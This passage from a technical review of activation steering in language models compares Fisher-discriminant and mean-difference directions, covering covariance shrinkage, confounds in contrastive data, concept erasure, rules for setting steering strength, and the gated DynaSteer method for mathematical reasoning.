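Here a larger λ only lowers J, because the example uses the true Σ_W. A ridge term helps when the estimate of Σ_W contains errors. With the misleading third axis from before, τ is (4 + 0.25 + 0.01)/3 = 1.42. Setting λ = τ shrinks the weight of that axis from 10 to 0.07 and raises J on new texts from 0.83 to 2.8. The mean difference gives 1.54. The best λ depends on how well the texts determine Σ_W. In the experiments by Sadeghi and Becker, probes worked best near λ = τ.

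### Choosing the amount of shrinkage

Statisticians often write the ridge correction as a weighted average,

(1 − γ)Σ_W + γτI, with γ between 0 and 1.

This pulls every eigenvalue towards the average eigenvalue τ, raising the small ones and lowering the large ones. It gives the same direction as a ridge term of λ = τγ/(1 − γ), so γ = ½ corresponds to λ = τ. Friedman's regularised discriminant analysis (1989) uses this formula with a second parameter that mixes each class's own covariance matrix with the pooled one. Only full pooling gives a straight boundary and therefore a single direction to steer along. Friedman argued that pooling can help even when the class covariances differ, because there are fewer numbers to estimate.

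Friedman chose both parameters by cross-validation. For each of 25 to 50 combinations, he left out one observation at a time, fitted the rule to the others and checked whether it classified the missing one correctly. Ledoit and Wolf instead calculate γ directly from the data used to estimate the covariance. Applied to the within-class deviations, their formula is approximately

γ = [(1/n²) Σᵢ ‖(hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ − Σ_W‖²] / ‖Σ_W − τI‖²,

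with γ set to 1 if the result is larger. Here μ is the mean of the class to which hᵢ belongs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The numerator estimates the sampling error in Σ_W, and the denominator measures how far Σ_W is from equal variance in all directions. A noisy estimate therefore gets more shrinkage, and so does one whose eigenvalues are nearly equal anyway.

Their estimate is a good starting point because it always has an inverse and requires no held-out texts. But it minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix rather than maximising class separation, and *A Direct Approach to Sparse Discriminant Analysis in Ultra-high Dimensions* points out that a better estimate of the inverse covariance doesn't necessarily give a better classifier. Separation can be measured directly on held-out texts. Ledoit and Wolf's later method, described in *Quadratic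 Shrinkage for Large Covariance Matrices*, keeps the sample eigenvectors and shrinks the inverse eigenvalues towards two targets. The result generally falls outside the ridge family.

For ridge regression with many small random effects, Dobriban and Wager show that the best penalty is d/n divided by the strength of the signal. This suggests a larger λ when there are fewer texts or the signal is weaker. Their formula doesn't carry over exactly to w_λ, because it assumes random regression weights instead of random mean differences.

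### A diagonal covariance

Another option is to keep the d variances on the diagonal of Σ_W and set all covariances to zero. Coordinate j then has weight δⱼ/s²ⱼ, where s²ⱼ is its within-class variance. Statisticians call the resulting classifier naive Bayes or the independence rule. For a 4,096-dimensional hidden state, it requires estimating 4,096 variances, whereas the full matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

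Bickel and Levina proved that this rule can be far better than the pseudo-inverse when texts are scarce. Suppose the Mahalanobis length of δ is at least c and the condition number of the correlation matrix is at most K. If log(d)/n goes to zero, the worst-case error rate approaches

1 − Φ(c√K/(1 + K)).

For c² = 5, this is 13% when K = 1, the same as for the optimal rule, and 35% when K = 30. They estimated K to be about 30 for a set of gene measurements from leukaemia patients, on which the diagonal rule performed much better than Fisher's.

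However, ignoring correlations can greatly reduce J. When all coordinates have the same variance, the diagonal rule gives the mean difference. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) also notes that this matches Fisher's rule only if the mean difference is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the diagonal rule would therefore reach a J of 1 instead of 5.3. The diagonal rule also depends on the coordinate system, since rotating the hidden states changes which correlations it ignores. The ridge family doesn't have this problem, because rotation leaves λI unchanged.

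Noise in δ itself affects both rules. The theorem assumes that the class means lie mostly in a limited number of coordinates. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (2008) shows that without such a restriction the diagonal rule may do no better than guessing, even on perfectly separable classes, because small errors in thousands of estimated means add up. With 250 texts per class, 4,096 dimensions and a J_max of 5, noise in δ would reduce J to about 0.66 even with the exact Σ_W. The Fisher correction makes the noise on every axis count equally. A ridge term reduces the contribution of axes whose variance is well below λ, so it also helps against errors in δ.

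### Fewer dimensions

One can also reduce the number of dimensions first. Principal component analysis finds the k orthogonal directions in which the hidden states vary most. If these form the columns of a matrix U, the Fisher direction within their span is

w = U(UᵀΣ_W U)⁻¹Uᵀδ.

The matrix to invert is now only k by k. But principal component analysis doesn't use the class labels, so it may discard the axes that distinguish the classes. In the two-dimensional worked example, keeping one component would leave only the noisy first coordinate, with a J of 1, which is even worse than the mean difference.

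Vogelstein, Bridgeford and colleagues (2017), in *Geometric Dimensionality Reduction for Subsequent Classification*, simulated this problem with 100 samples in 1,000 dimensions. When the mean difference was perpendicular to the directions of largest variance, discriminant analysis on the top three within-class components performed at chance. Adding the mean difference to the components brought performance close to the optimum. Including it seems a sensible minimum for hidden states too, since the directions of largest variance may reflect topic or length more than the behaviour of interest.

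Working on single attention heads reduces the dimension without a statistical procedure. Each layer of Llama 3 8B has 32 heads that work in parallel, and each head produces a vector of 128 numbers. With 500 texts, Σ_W for one head is invertible, and by the rule above, the direction computed from the estimated covariance achieves about three quarters of J_max. The attention block's output matrix then converts a push on that head into a push on the residual stream. However, finding a separate direction for each head ignores correlations between heads, and a behaviour may be spread over many of them. The model also has 1,024 heads, so the one that best separates the training texts will rank first partly by luck, and researchers therefore also need held-out texts to choose a head.

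### A procedure for estimating the direction

The ridge family is a reasonable default because it includes the mean difference as a limiting case and has only one parameter to choose, λ. The following steps estimate w_λ for one layer.

1. **Collect the hidden states.** Record one vector per text at the same layer and token position, and divide the texts into a set for estimating the direction, a set for choosing λ and a set for the final test. Keep texts that share a question or belong to the same contrastive pair in the same set. Otherwise the held-out scores will look too good.

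2. **Centre by class.** Compute the two class means and their difference δ from the estimation set. Subtract from each hidden state the mean of its own class, and stack the results as the rows of an n × d matrix X. Then Σ_W = XᵀX/(n − 2), and τ is the sum of the squared entries of X divided by (n − 2)d.

3. **Choose λ on held-out data.** Sadeghi and Becker used 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, each about three times the previous one, plus the mean difference itself. For a probe, select the value with the highest AUROC on the second set. If the purpose is steering, compare the steering effects at an equal side effect instead, since the best value may differ.

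4. **Solve without forming the inverse.** When n is smaller than d, solve the n × n system (XXᵀ + (n − 2)λI)a = Xδ and set w = δ − Xᵀa. This gives exactly the direction of (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ. To try many values of λ, compute the eigenvectors vₖ once from a thin singular value decomposition of X and reuse them in the formula that splits δ. Ramey, Stein and colleagues (2016) use a similar reduction to a smaller subspace to speed up cross-validation for a version of Friedman's classifier. Ridge regression of the class labels on the hidden states, with an unpenalised intercept and a penalty of (n − 2)λ, also gives the same direction.

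5. **Normalise.** Divide w by its length, so that the steering strength α has the same meaning for every λ. As with the Fisher direction, the sign needs no correction.

6. **Check stability by resampling.** Repeat the estimation on random halves of the estimation set, with the same multiple of τ, and compute the cosine similarity between the resulting directions. Drawing texts with replacement, as the bootstrap does, is less suitable here because the duplicates lower the rank of Σ_W further. Sadeghi and Becker resample only the test items, so their intervals leave out the uncertainty in the direction itself. If the cosines are low, check whether the directions still give similar scores to held-out texts of the same class. When the scores disagree as well, use a larger λ or collect more texts.

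## Why the best separating direction need not be the best push

The Fisher criterion measures how well a score separates unmodified hidden states. Steering changes a hidden state that later layers then process, so using the Fisher direction as a push needs separate justification.

### Arguments for pushing along the Fisher direction

One argument for the Fisher direction is that it gives little weight to axes that vary widely within both sets. On these axes, the gap between the sets' means may reflect topic or length more than the behaviour, but a push along δ still moves the state by the full gap.

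If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the gradient of the log-odds is Σ_W⁻¹δ at every point. A step in that direction therefore raises the odds that a state belongs to the positive set more than any other step of the same length.

A push along the Fisher direction w is also the shortest way to raise the probe score wᵀh by a given amount, whatever the distribution of h. To raise the score by t, a push u must satisfy wᵀu = t. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, u then has length at least t/‖w‖, and only a push along w is that short. In the worked example with δ = (2, 1) and w = (0.5, 4), the mean scores of the two classes differ by 5. Starting from the negative mean, a push along w reaches the positive mean's score with length 5/√16.25 ≈ 1.24, whereas a push along δ needs length 2.24.

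Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, use a similar shortest-path argument to defend the mean difference. They compute δ from examples in a model's own fine-tuning data and prove that this δ is the shortest way across the boundary between the classes. The proof assumes that the density of all hidden states is elliptical, meaning it depends only on the Mahalanobis distance from the centre. It also assumes that a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly and is perpendicular to one of the principal axes. Reflecting the hidden states across that axis then changes neither the density nor the labels, so the class means differ only along the axis and δ is perpendicular to the boundary.

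The principal-axis assumption in Bodin and colleagues' argument makes δ an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is exactly the condition under which δ and the Fisher direction coincide. They call the assumption mild because the axis may have any variance, but without it the shortest-path argument favours the Fisher direction. If the boundary is perpendicular to an arbitrary vector n and the density is elliptical with covariance Σ, the class means differ along Σn, so the shortest route across the boundary, n, is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. This is the Fisher direction, because replacing Σ_W with the total covariance doesn't change it.

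All of these arguments measure success by the probe score or by a boundary between two sets of texts. None of them shows that the model's behaviour changes when the score does.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists faced a related problem when they interpreted the weights of classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish two vectors for the same signal. The filter extracts the signal from the measurements, and the pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. A brain–computer interface needs a good filter, but a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern and could remove the wrong tissue by relying on the filter.

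Their simplest example has two channels. The first records the signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal never appears in the second channel.

In another example, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The Fisher direction is proportional to (1, 2). It gives twice as much weight to the second channel, where the means don't differ, and this raises the correlation between score and class label from 0.83 to 0.92. Adding the same vector to the state as a push would move it mostly along the second channel, which is unrelated to the class.

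Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert a filter into its pattern. They write the centred data as the extracted signal times a pattern a, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the signal. For a single filter w, this forces

a = Σ_h w / (wᵀΣ_h w),

where Σ_h is the total covariance of the hidden states. The same vector comes from regressing every coordinate of h on the score wᵀh.

For the Fisher filter, the result is the mean difference. If a share π of the texts is positive, the total covariance is the within-class covariance plus the spread between the two means:

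Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π)δδᵀ.

Multiplying by w = Σ_W⁻¹δ gives

Σ_h w = δ + π(1 − π)δ(δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ) = [1 + π(1 − π)J_max] δ.

The expression in square brackets is a number, so the pattern is proportional to δ. Sadeghi and Becker note this proportionality when explaining why probing and steering may favour different directions. Dividing by wᵀΣ_h w, which equals J_max times the same number, gives a = δ/J_max. A change of one unit in the Fisher score therefore corresponds to an average change of δ/J_max in the hidden state, and the full gap of J_max between the class scores corresponds to δ.

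If the classes share a covariance, the calculation holds even within a single class, because Σ_W w = δ. Among texts with the same label, those with higher Fisher scores differ from the others, on average, along δ. This is a good reason to push along δ if the aim is to imitate how hidden states naturally vary with the behaviour.

### Two ways of measuring a short push

In the worked example, the push of length 1.24 along w moves the state by about (0.15, 1.23), although the classes differ by (2, 1). It covers only 8% of the gap on the first coordinate and overshoots on the second. Its Mahalanobis length is 2.46, compared with 2.24 for the push along δ.

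This ordering holds in general. Of all pushes that raise the Fisher score by t, the one with the smallest Mahalanobis length, which measures distance relative to the data's own spread, is always parallel to the mean difference δ. This is because the score rises fastest along z in whitened coordinates, and converting z back into a displacement of the original hidden state gives Σ_W^(1/2)z = δ. The push with the smallest ordinary (Euclidean) length is along the Fisher direction. Mahalanobis length seems more relevant if later layers behave unpredictably on rare hidden states.

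The difference is small in two dimensions but can grow quickly. Suppose a third axis has a class gap of 0.1 and a true variance of 0.01, so the gap is one standard deviation. The Fisher direction becomes (0.5, 4, 10). Pushing along it until the state reaches the positive mean's score moves the state by 0.52 on the third axis, five times the class gap. This push has a Mahalanobis length of 5.2, compared with 2.4 for the push along δ, and it ends about 4.6 standard deviations from the positive mean.

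The effect of pushing along w also depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose we record the first coordinate of the worked example in units ten times smaller. The mean difference becomes (20, 1) and still describes the same displacement. The Fisher direction becomes (0.05, 4), which gives every text the same score as before. But adding (0.05, 4) to the hidden state amounts to adding (0.005, 4) in the old units, which is a different push from the original (0.5, 4). Because displacements and weights transform differently, Sadeghi and Becker use different formulas to carry steering directions and probes from one model to another. The coordinates of a real model are not completely arbitrary, since its normalisation layers rescale the state by a measure of its Euclidean length. That gives Euclidean length some meaning but doesn't make it the right measure of disturbance.

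### An overlapping feature in "The Geometry of Truth"

Marks and Tegmark (2023) largely introduced this distinction to the study of language models in *The Geometry of Truth*, where they looked for a direction that represents whether a statement is true. In their toy case, the hidden states of true and false statements differ by a shift along a truth direction. The hidden states also vary with a second feature that is unrelated to truth, but whose direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression finds the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the true and false statements, and this is not the truth direction.

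To put numbers on this, let truth lie along (1, 0) and the other feature along (1, 1). If the second feature varies a lot and there is little other noise, the best probe is close to (1, −1), because that combination cancels the second feature. But

(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1),

so adding this vector raises truth by two units and lowers the other feature by one. Adding the mean difference, (1, 0), changes only truth.

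In this example, a push along the probe direction changes truth by 1.41 units, compared with 1 unit for a push of equal length along δ. But the push along the probe direction also changes the second feature, and which effect matters more depends on what that feature does in the model.

Marks and Tegmark used the plain mean difference as a probe, which they called mass-mean probing. For test statements from the same distribution as the training data, they multiplied the mean difference by the inverse covariance, which gives the Fisher direction. In their interventions, adding vectors along the mean difference effectively changed how the model treated true and false statements, and could do so better than adding the direction of a trained probe. These 2023 results cover one concept. They motivated later comparisons, but they don't compare the directions with side effects held equal.

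Their conclusion that mass-mean probing "better identifies truth directions" also calls for some caution. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate probes on held-out statements, and mass-mean probes were reasonably accurate. The toy case predicts this, because a probe that cancels the second feature should detect truth more accurately on similar texts. Such a result is little evidence about which vector is the truth direction.

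### What later layers respond to

Suppose f(h) measures the behaviour of interest, for example the log-odds that the model gives a sycophantic answer. Let r be the gradient of f with respect to the hidden state. For a small strength α,

f(h + αu) ≈ f(h) + α rᵀu.

To first order, the effect of a push u depends only on rᵀu. The vector r is determined by the weights of the later layers and the current prompt. δ and Σ_W do not appear in r because they describe where hidden states lie before those layers process them.

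The next table returns to the worked example and gives rᵀu for pushes of length 1, with r also scaled to length 1.

| Later layers respond along | Push along δ | Push along w |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate, (1, 0) | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Second coordinate, (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Mean difference, (2, 1) | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Fisher direction, (0.5, 4) | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Difference of coordinates, (1, −1) | 0.32 | −0.61 |

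All five rows are compatible with the same two sets of texts. δ is about seven times as effective as w if the later layers use the noisy first coordinate, but w is better if they use something close to the best available probe. In the last row, w pushes the behaviour the wrong way.

Comparing directions at an equal side effect changes the formula but leads to the same conclusion. For small pushes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions on unrelated text before and after steering is approximately ½α²uᵀFu. Here F is the average Fisher information matrix of the next-token distribution with respect to h. The best push maximises

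(rᵀu)² / (uᵀFu),

and is therefore proportional to F⁻¹r if F has an inverse. This is a Rayleigh quotient like the Fisher criterion, with r in place of δ and F in place of Σ_W. The data would determine the best push only if training had brought these quantities into line with each other, and one has to establish that by experiment.

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether behaviour responds only to the component of the push along δ. In the notation used here, this would mean that r is parallel to δ. If so, the effect of a direction relative to that of δ should equal its cosine with δ, multiplied by how much harder one can push along it for the same side effect. This prediction matched the shape of their measured steering curves well, although for sentiment in two models the components perpendicular to δ also had an effect.

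Park and colleagues' theory, which unifies reading and steering, uses a causal inner product that measures angles with the inverse covariance of the vectors the model uses to score output words. This inner product is meant to make two concepts perpendicular when they can vary independently. Under it, a concept's probe and its steering vector correspond to each other, and in ordinary coordinates a matrix converts one into the other. The relation δ = Σ_W w has the same form, but its matrix is estimated from hidden states instead of output-word vectors. Sadeghi and Becker point out that the theory leaves open whether the best probe also steers best in the ordinary geometry of the hidden state.

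### Many vectors with the same effect

Even perfect knowledge of a model's behaviour wouldn't determine a unique steering vector. If only rᵀu matters, adding any vector perpendicular to r has no effect, which leaves 4,095 free dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend this to the model's whole output using the Jacobian, the matrix that converts a small change in h into changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. Any vector that this matrix maps to zero can be added to a steering vector without changing those scores to first order.

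Vectors that have no effect on the output need not exist. The Jacobian has far more rows (about 50,000, one per vocabulary token) than columns (roughly 4,000, one per hidden-state dimension), so it could have full rank. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect its effective rank to be much lower because outputs vary in relatively few ways. Their argument also works only if the same vectors have no effect on any prompt's output, but the Jacobian changes from prompt to prompt.

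Their experiment used vectors for formality, politeness and humour in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They mixed each vector with a random perpendicular one, keeping the total length about the same, and scored the generated texts with word lists and simple measures of style. The mixed and original vectors gave almost the same scores, with average differences of 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama.

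However, the random vectors alone scored between 96% and 102% as high as the original ones. The theory requires that a random vector have no effect on the output, so steering with it alone should leave the trait at its unsteered level. Scores this close suggest that the original vectors barely changed the measure either, so the experiment only weakly supports the theory. The mathematical point still holds wherever the Jacobian has a null space, so successful steering along δ or w is not evidence that the model uses that exact direction.

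### Choosing a push when the response is unknown

Another approach is to treat r as unknown and ask which push is safest, as Nora Belrose did in a blog post for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. The labels on the contrastive sets may be noisy, or the model may use a concept that is related to the labels but not identical. Human misconceptions about what is true could cause either problem.

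Belrose assumes that the model's own concept has a linear predictor βᵀh + b whose expected loss on the labels is lower than that of the best constant guess. She calls such a predictor admissible and proves that, for any convex loss that falls as the score moves towards the correct label, every admissible predictor satisfies βᵀδ > 0.

The proof is by contradiction. If βᵀδ were zero or negative, the positive class's average score would be no higher than the negative class's. Replacing every score in a class with the class average can't raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Moving both averages to the overall mean can't raise it either, because neither average moves in the wrong direction for its class. Every input now gets the same score, and this constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor, so the predictor was not admissible.

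A push along the mean difference δ therefore raises the score of every admissible predictor. It is the only direction, up to length, that does so, because for any other direction u, some β has βᵀδ > 0 but βᵀu < 0, and this β can be rescaled to be admissible. In the last row of the table above, for example, a probe along (1, −1) does better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.63, but a push along w lowers its score.

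This guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size, because β can be almost perpendicular to δ. It also protects against predictors that barely beat a constant guess, which may be more caution than necessary. The post notes that if β is known, the most effective push of a given length is along β.

Between these extremes, the push with the best worst-case effect again has the ridge form (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ. This assumes that the within-class correlation between the score βᵀh and the Fisher score is at least some chosen minimum, and that β is scaled so that its score has a within-class variance of 1. In the worked example, a minimum correlation of 1 gives the Fisher direction, 0.9 gives a direction about 45° from δ (λ ≈ 0.22τ), and 0.55 or lower gives δ itself. A ridge term can therefore account for uncertainty about what the model responds to, as well as uncertainty about the estimated covariance.

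### Erasing a concept with both vectors

Erasure gives the two vectors separate jobs. Its aim is to change hidden states so that no linear probe can predict the concept better than a constant guess. According to EleutherAI, it is necessary and sufficient for this to neutralise the span of δ. LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, does so with the smallest average squared change to the hidden states. For two classes it amounts to

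h′ = h − [wᵀ(h − m̄) / (wᵀδ)] δ,

where m̄ is the mean of all hidden states. The Fisher direction determines how much to remove from each state, and the removal takes place along δ.

In the worked example with classes of equal size, LEACE changes the states by an average squared distance of 2.25. Projecting out δ also erases the concept but changes them by 4.5, because it removes a lot of unrelated variation in the noisy first coordinate. Projecting out w doesn't erase the concept, since the class means still differ by about (1.85, −0.23) and a new probe reaches an AUROC of 0.75.

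A second EleutherAI post derives a version for cases in which the label of every text is known. With y = 1 for positive texts and y = 0 for negative ones, it is

h′ = h − (y − π)δ.

The Fisher direction no longer appears because it was used only to estimate the label. Removing linearly readable information doesn't ensure that later layers behave differently, so erasure is not the same as steering. But the erasure result does support using w to decide how far a state needs to move and δ as the direction to move it.

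### Does the correction remove confounds?

A confound is a property other than the intended behaviour that also differs between the sets. One might hope that the Fisher correction removes it, since the correction reduces the influence of irrelevant variation. For uncorrelated coordinates, the answer follows directly from the formula. A confound that shifts the means by c in a dimension with within-class variance s² gets a weight of

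c / s².

The behaviour's weight is δ₁/σ₁², where δ₁ is its gap and σ₁² is its variance within the sets. The ratio of the confound's weight to the behaviour's is therefore σ₁²/s² times the ratio in the mean difference, where s² is the confound's variance. The ratio shrinks if the confound varies more than the behaviour within the sets and grows if it varies less.

The answer letters in multiple-choice contrastive pairs illustrate both cases. Suppose hidden states for "A" and "B" lie 10 units apart on one axis, with a variance of 0.25 around each letter. The behaviour separates the means of the two sets by 1 unit on another axis, where the variance is 1. If "A" is the sycophantic answer in 60% of the questions, the means differ by only 2 units on the letter axis, and mixing letters within each set raises the variance there to 24.25. If "A" is always the sycophantic answer, the means differ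 by 10 units and the variance stays at 0.25. The table gives the weight of the letter axis divided by the weight of the behaviour axis.

| Sycophantic answer is "A" | Mean difference | Ridge, λ = 1 | Fisher direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 60% of questions | 2 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| In all questions | 10 | 16 | 40 |

In the first case, the correction almost removes the letter from the direction. In the second, it makes the problem four times worse, because a property that never varies within a set looks like an ideal class marker. The ridge term limits this effect but doesn't reverse it. No method based only on δ and Σ_W can identify the letter as irrelevant, because nothing in the data distinguishes it from the behaviour.

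The second case is common in contrastive data. In the sets behind persona vectors, for example, if all trait-eliciting instructions leave the same trace in the hidden states, that trace stays nearly constant within the positive set, even though the phrasing varies. The Fisher correction can suppress such properties only if they vary within the sets, because otherwise Σ_W lacks the information it needs. Balancing the letters, mixing prompt templates or adding examples where the trait and the instruction disagree would introduce that variation.

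## Applying the direction: strength, gating and the DynaSteer system

Additive steering needs a strength as well as a direction. The mean difference δ has a natural strength, because adding δ moves the negative set's mean exactly onto the positive set's mean. The length of the raw Fisher vector w = Σ_W⁻¹δ doesn't provide a natural strength in this way.

### Why the raw Fisher vector has no natural strength

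The entries of w are measured in score per unit of activation, while the entries of a hidden state are activations. In the worked example with δ = (2, 1) and w = (0.5, 4), adding w once raises the Fisher score by wᵀw = 16.25, more than three times the gap of 5 between the class means. A strength of 5/16.25 ≈ 0.31 closes the gap. Multiplying all the hidden states by 10 would divide w by 10 and raise the required strength to about 31.

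Real models differ far more than this. When the within-class variance is the same in every direction, steering with the raw vector closes the gap if the strength equals that variance. Judging by the average variances that Sadeghi and Becker measured, this strength would be several hundred thousand times larger in Gemma 3 12B than in Llama 3.1 8B. Rescaling w to length 1 removes the arbitrary factor, but one still has to decide how far to move the state.

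### Three ways to set the strength

One rule makes the push a fixed fraction c of the state's own length:

h + c‖h‖ w/‖w‖.

With c = 0.1, the push turns the state by at most about 6°. The rule scales the push to the length of the state, which can differ between layers, and persona vectors use a similar rule. But much of that length can come from a component that both sets share. If the class means in the worked example lay about 100 units from the origin, c = 0.1 would give a push of length 10, about eight times the 1.24 needed to close the gap. Papernotes' *Spherical Steering* summarises a variant that rotates the state towards the normalised mean difference and then restores its original length. This controls the angle, but the angle doesn't depend on the distance between the classes either.

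A second rule uses the gap between the projected class means:

h + s(wᵀδ / wᵀw) w.

With s = 1, a state at the negative mean reaches the positive mean's score. Multiplying w by any nonzero number leaves the push unchanged, so the length of w no longer matters. Replacing the fixed gap wᵀδ with each state's own shortfall, wᵀμ₊ − wᵀh, brings every state to the same score. It's best to measure the gap on held-out texts, because w partly fits chance differences between the training means, which usually makes the training gap too large. But this rule controls only the score. In the earlier three-axis example, a push that closed the gap along w still left the state 4.6 standard deviations from the positive mean.

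The third rule limits how far the steered state may lie from the states that naturally show the behaviour. Results by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, support such a limit. Across several ways of controlling a model, they found that stronger control brings out more of the target concept but makes the text less coherent and valid. They attribute most of this loss to interventions that push the hidden states outside the region where the model generates valid text.

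Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, turn this idea into a formula for the strength. They record hidden states at the last token of each prompt and divide the prompts by whether the model naturally shows the behaviour. In each layer, they reduce the dimension by principal component analysis and measure the Mahalanobis distance D from the positive set. The strength is then the largest α that satisfies

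D(h + αδ) ≤ ε,

where ε is the 95th percentile of the distances. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality, aα² + bα + c ≤ 0, whose larger root is

α = (−b + √(b² − 4ac)) / (2a).

If no α brings the state within the limit, they set α to −b/(2a), which brings the state as close to the limit as possible. They steer only in layers where δ classifies its own training data with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines the share of positives found with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

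In the worked example, with Gaussian classes and no dimension reduction, ε is 2.45. A state at the negative mean gets α = 2.1, which takes it well past the positive mean. A state already at the positive mean still gets α = 1.1. The rule therefore limits the size of the push but doesn't determine whether a state needs one.

Vogels and colleagues tested In-Distribution Steering on seven datasets and six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They compared it with contrastive activation addition at two fixed strengths and with MERA, which steers along a linear probe's direction only if the probe predicts an error above a calibrated threshold. They measured steering with a score called SPI, where higher is better. Averaged over all models and datasets, SPI was 0.38 for In-Distribution Steering, 0.32 for MERA, and 0.20 and 0.15 for the fixed strengths. But the results were uneven. On the knowledge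 test MMLU with Qwen 2.5 7B, In-Distribution Steering scored −0.49, while both fixed strengths scored slightly above zero.

These experiments used δ for the push, and replacing it with w would be risky because principal component analysis tends to discard the low-variance directions in which w often points. A push along w then has almost no component in the reduced space, so a is close to zero and the formula allows a very large α. In the worked example, if only one principal component is kept, a push along w from the negative mean could end about 49 standard deviations from the positive mean on the second coordinate and still count as within the distribution. Without the reduction, the limit works for both directions, and the longest permitted push raises the Fisher score by 10.5 along δ and by 8.7 along w.

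### Deciding when to intervene

A steering rule that adapts to the hidden state has the general form

h + g(wᵀh) u,

where the gate g decides when and how strongly to intervene and u is the push. A direction that separates the classes well is a natural choice for the gate, whereas the previous section gave several reasons to push along δ. Nothing in the formula requires both to use the same vector.

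Adaptive strength is now common. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STYLITRUTH*, for example, vary it from token to token when they steer a model towards a writing style without making it less truthful. The most developed use of a Fisher direction in a gate is DynaSteer, a system for mathematical reasoning that Wang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Its gate is

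g = α · tanh(ReLU((μ₊ − wᵀh)/σ₊)).

In this formula, μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the positive states' scores. The fraction measures how many standard deviations the state's score lies below the positive mean. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a state that scores above the positive mean is not steered. For positive inputs, tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the gate never exceeds α. The gate is 0.462α for a score 0.5 standard deviations below the positive mean, 0.905α at 1.5 below, and 0.995α at 3 below.

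The gate doesn't depend on the length of w, because μ₊, wᵀh and σ₊ all scale with it. DynaSteer then multiplies the gate by the Fisher vector to get the push, and its published formulas use the unnormalized vector Σ⁻¹δ. The length of the push is therefore still arbitrary, and α has to compensate for it.

If the scores are symmetric, half of the positive states lie below their own mean, so the gate steers many states that need no steering. For Gaussian scores, the average steering strength on the positive set is 0.28α, however far apart the classes are. In the worked example, this average is 0.40 times the average on the negative set if the gate uses δ, and 0.31 times if it uses w. Perfect separation would lower the ratio only to 0.28. If the gate instead opened one standard deviation below the positive mean, it would leave 84% of the positive states unsteered rather than 50%.

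Wang and colleagues report that, with the mean-difference direction, the ratio of unintended intervention on correct reasoning to intervention on wrong reasoning was 0.394. They also report, with plots, that the Fisher direction considerably reduces the overlap between the score distributions for correct and wrong reasoning. If their ratio compares average gate strengths and the scores are roughly Gaussian, the ratio for the Fisher direction should lie between 0.28 and 0.394, which would be a modest improvement in the gate.

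### How DynaSteer finds and applies its directions

DynaSteer first needs examples of good and bad reasoning. It is hard to judge directly whether a sentence in the middle of a solution is on the right track, so Wang and colleagues check whether the model reaches the correct answer from there. The model solves problems from the training sets of GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems). At sentences where its average uncertainty about the next token is high, it completes the solution ten times. The researchers label the state at that sentence positive if all ten answers are correct and negative if all ten are wrong, and they discard mixed cases.

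This filter is strict, since a state from which the model succeeds 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of ten correct answers. The labels measure whether this model is likely to reach the right answer, so a correct sentence can get a negative label if the model always makes a mistake later.

Wang and colleagues next select attention heads by training a linear probe on the output of every head and keeping the heads whose probes best distinguish positive from negative states. Accuracy on MATH500, a test set of 500 competition problems, was highest with 32 heads. A more powerful type of probe raised the accuracy of detecting good reasoning from about 78% to 84% but left the final results about the same.

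DynaSteer then pairs positive and negative states that follow the same context and groups the differences h⁺ − h⁻ by k-means, which assigns each difference to the nearest of M cluster centres. The clusters are meant to capture different kinds of reasoning, such as symbolic logic and arithmetic. With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on MATH500 was 72.8% with one cluster, 74.8% with five and 72.4% with eight. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline at eight to having fewer samples for each covariance matrix.

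Each cluster gets its own Fisher direction in each selected head, so five clusters and 32 heads require 160 directions. To keep the covariance invertible, the appendix replaces Σ_W by

(1 − ζ)Σ_W + ζI,

and sets ζ by the method of Ledoit and Wolf. Their method, however, shrinks the matrix towards τI, so with I in its place the effect of a given ζ depends on the scale of the hidden states. Common software for the Ledoit–Wolf estimate uses τI, so the code may behave better than the printed formula.

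While solving a new problem, the model first writes each sentence without steering. If the sentence's average entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, is above the 80th percentile of the training data, DynaSteer discards the sentence and steers the selected heads while the model rewrites it. Without this rollback, a wrong sentence would stay in the context. DynaSteer intervenes only in the early part of a solution because later errors proved hard to correct.

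A new state has no partner from which to compute a difference, so DynaSteer can't assign it to a cluster in the way it grouped the training pairs. It therefore adds the pushes from all clusters, each with its own gate:

h + Σₘ gₘ(h) wₘ.

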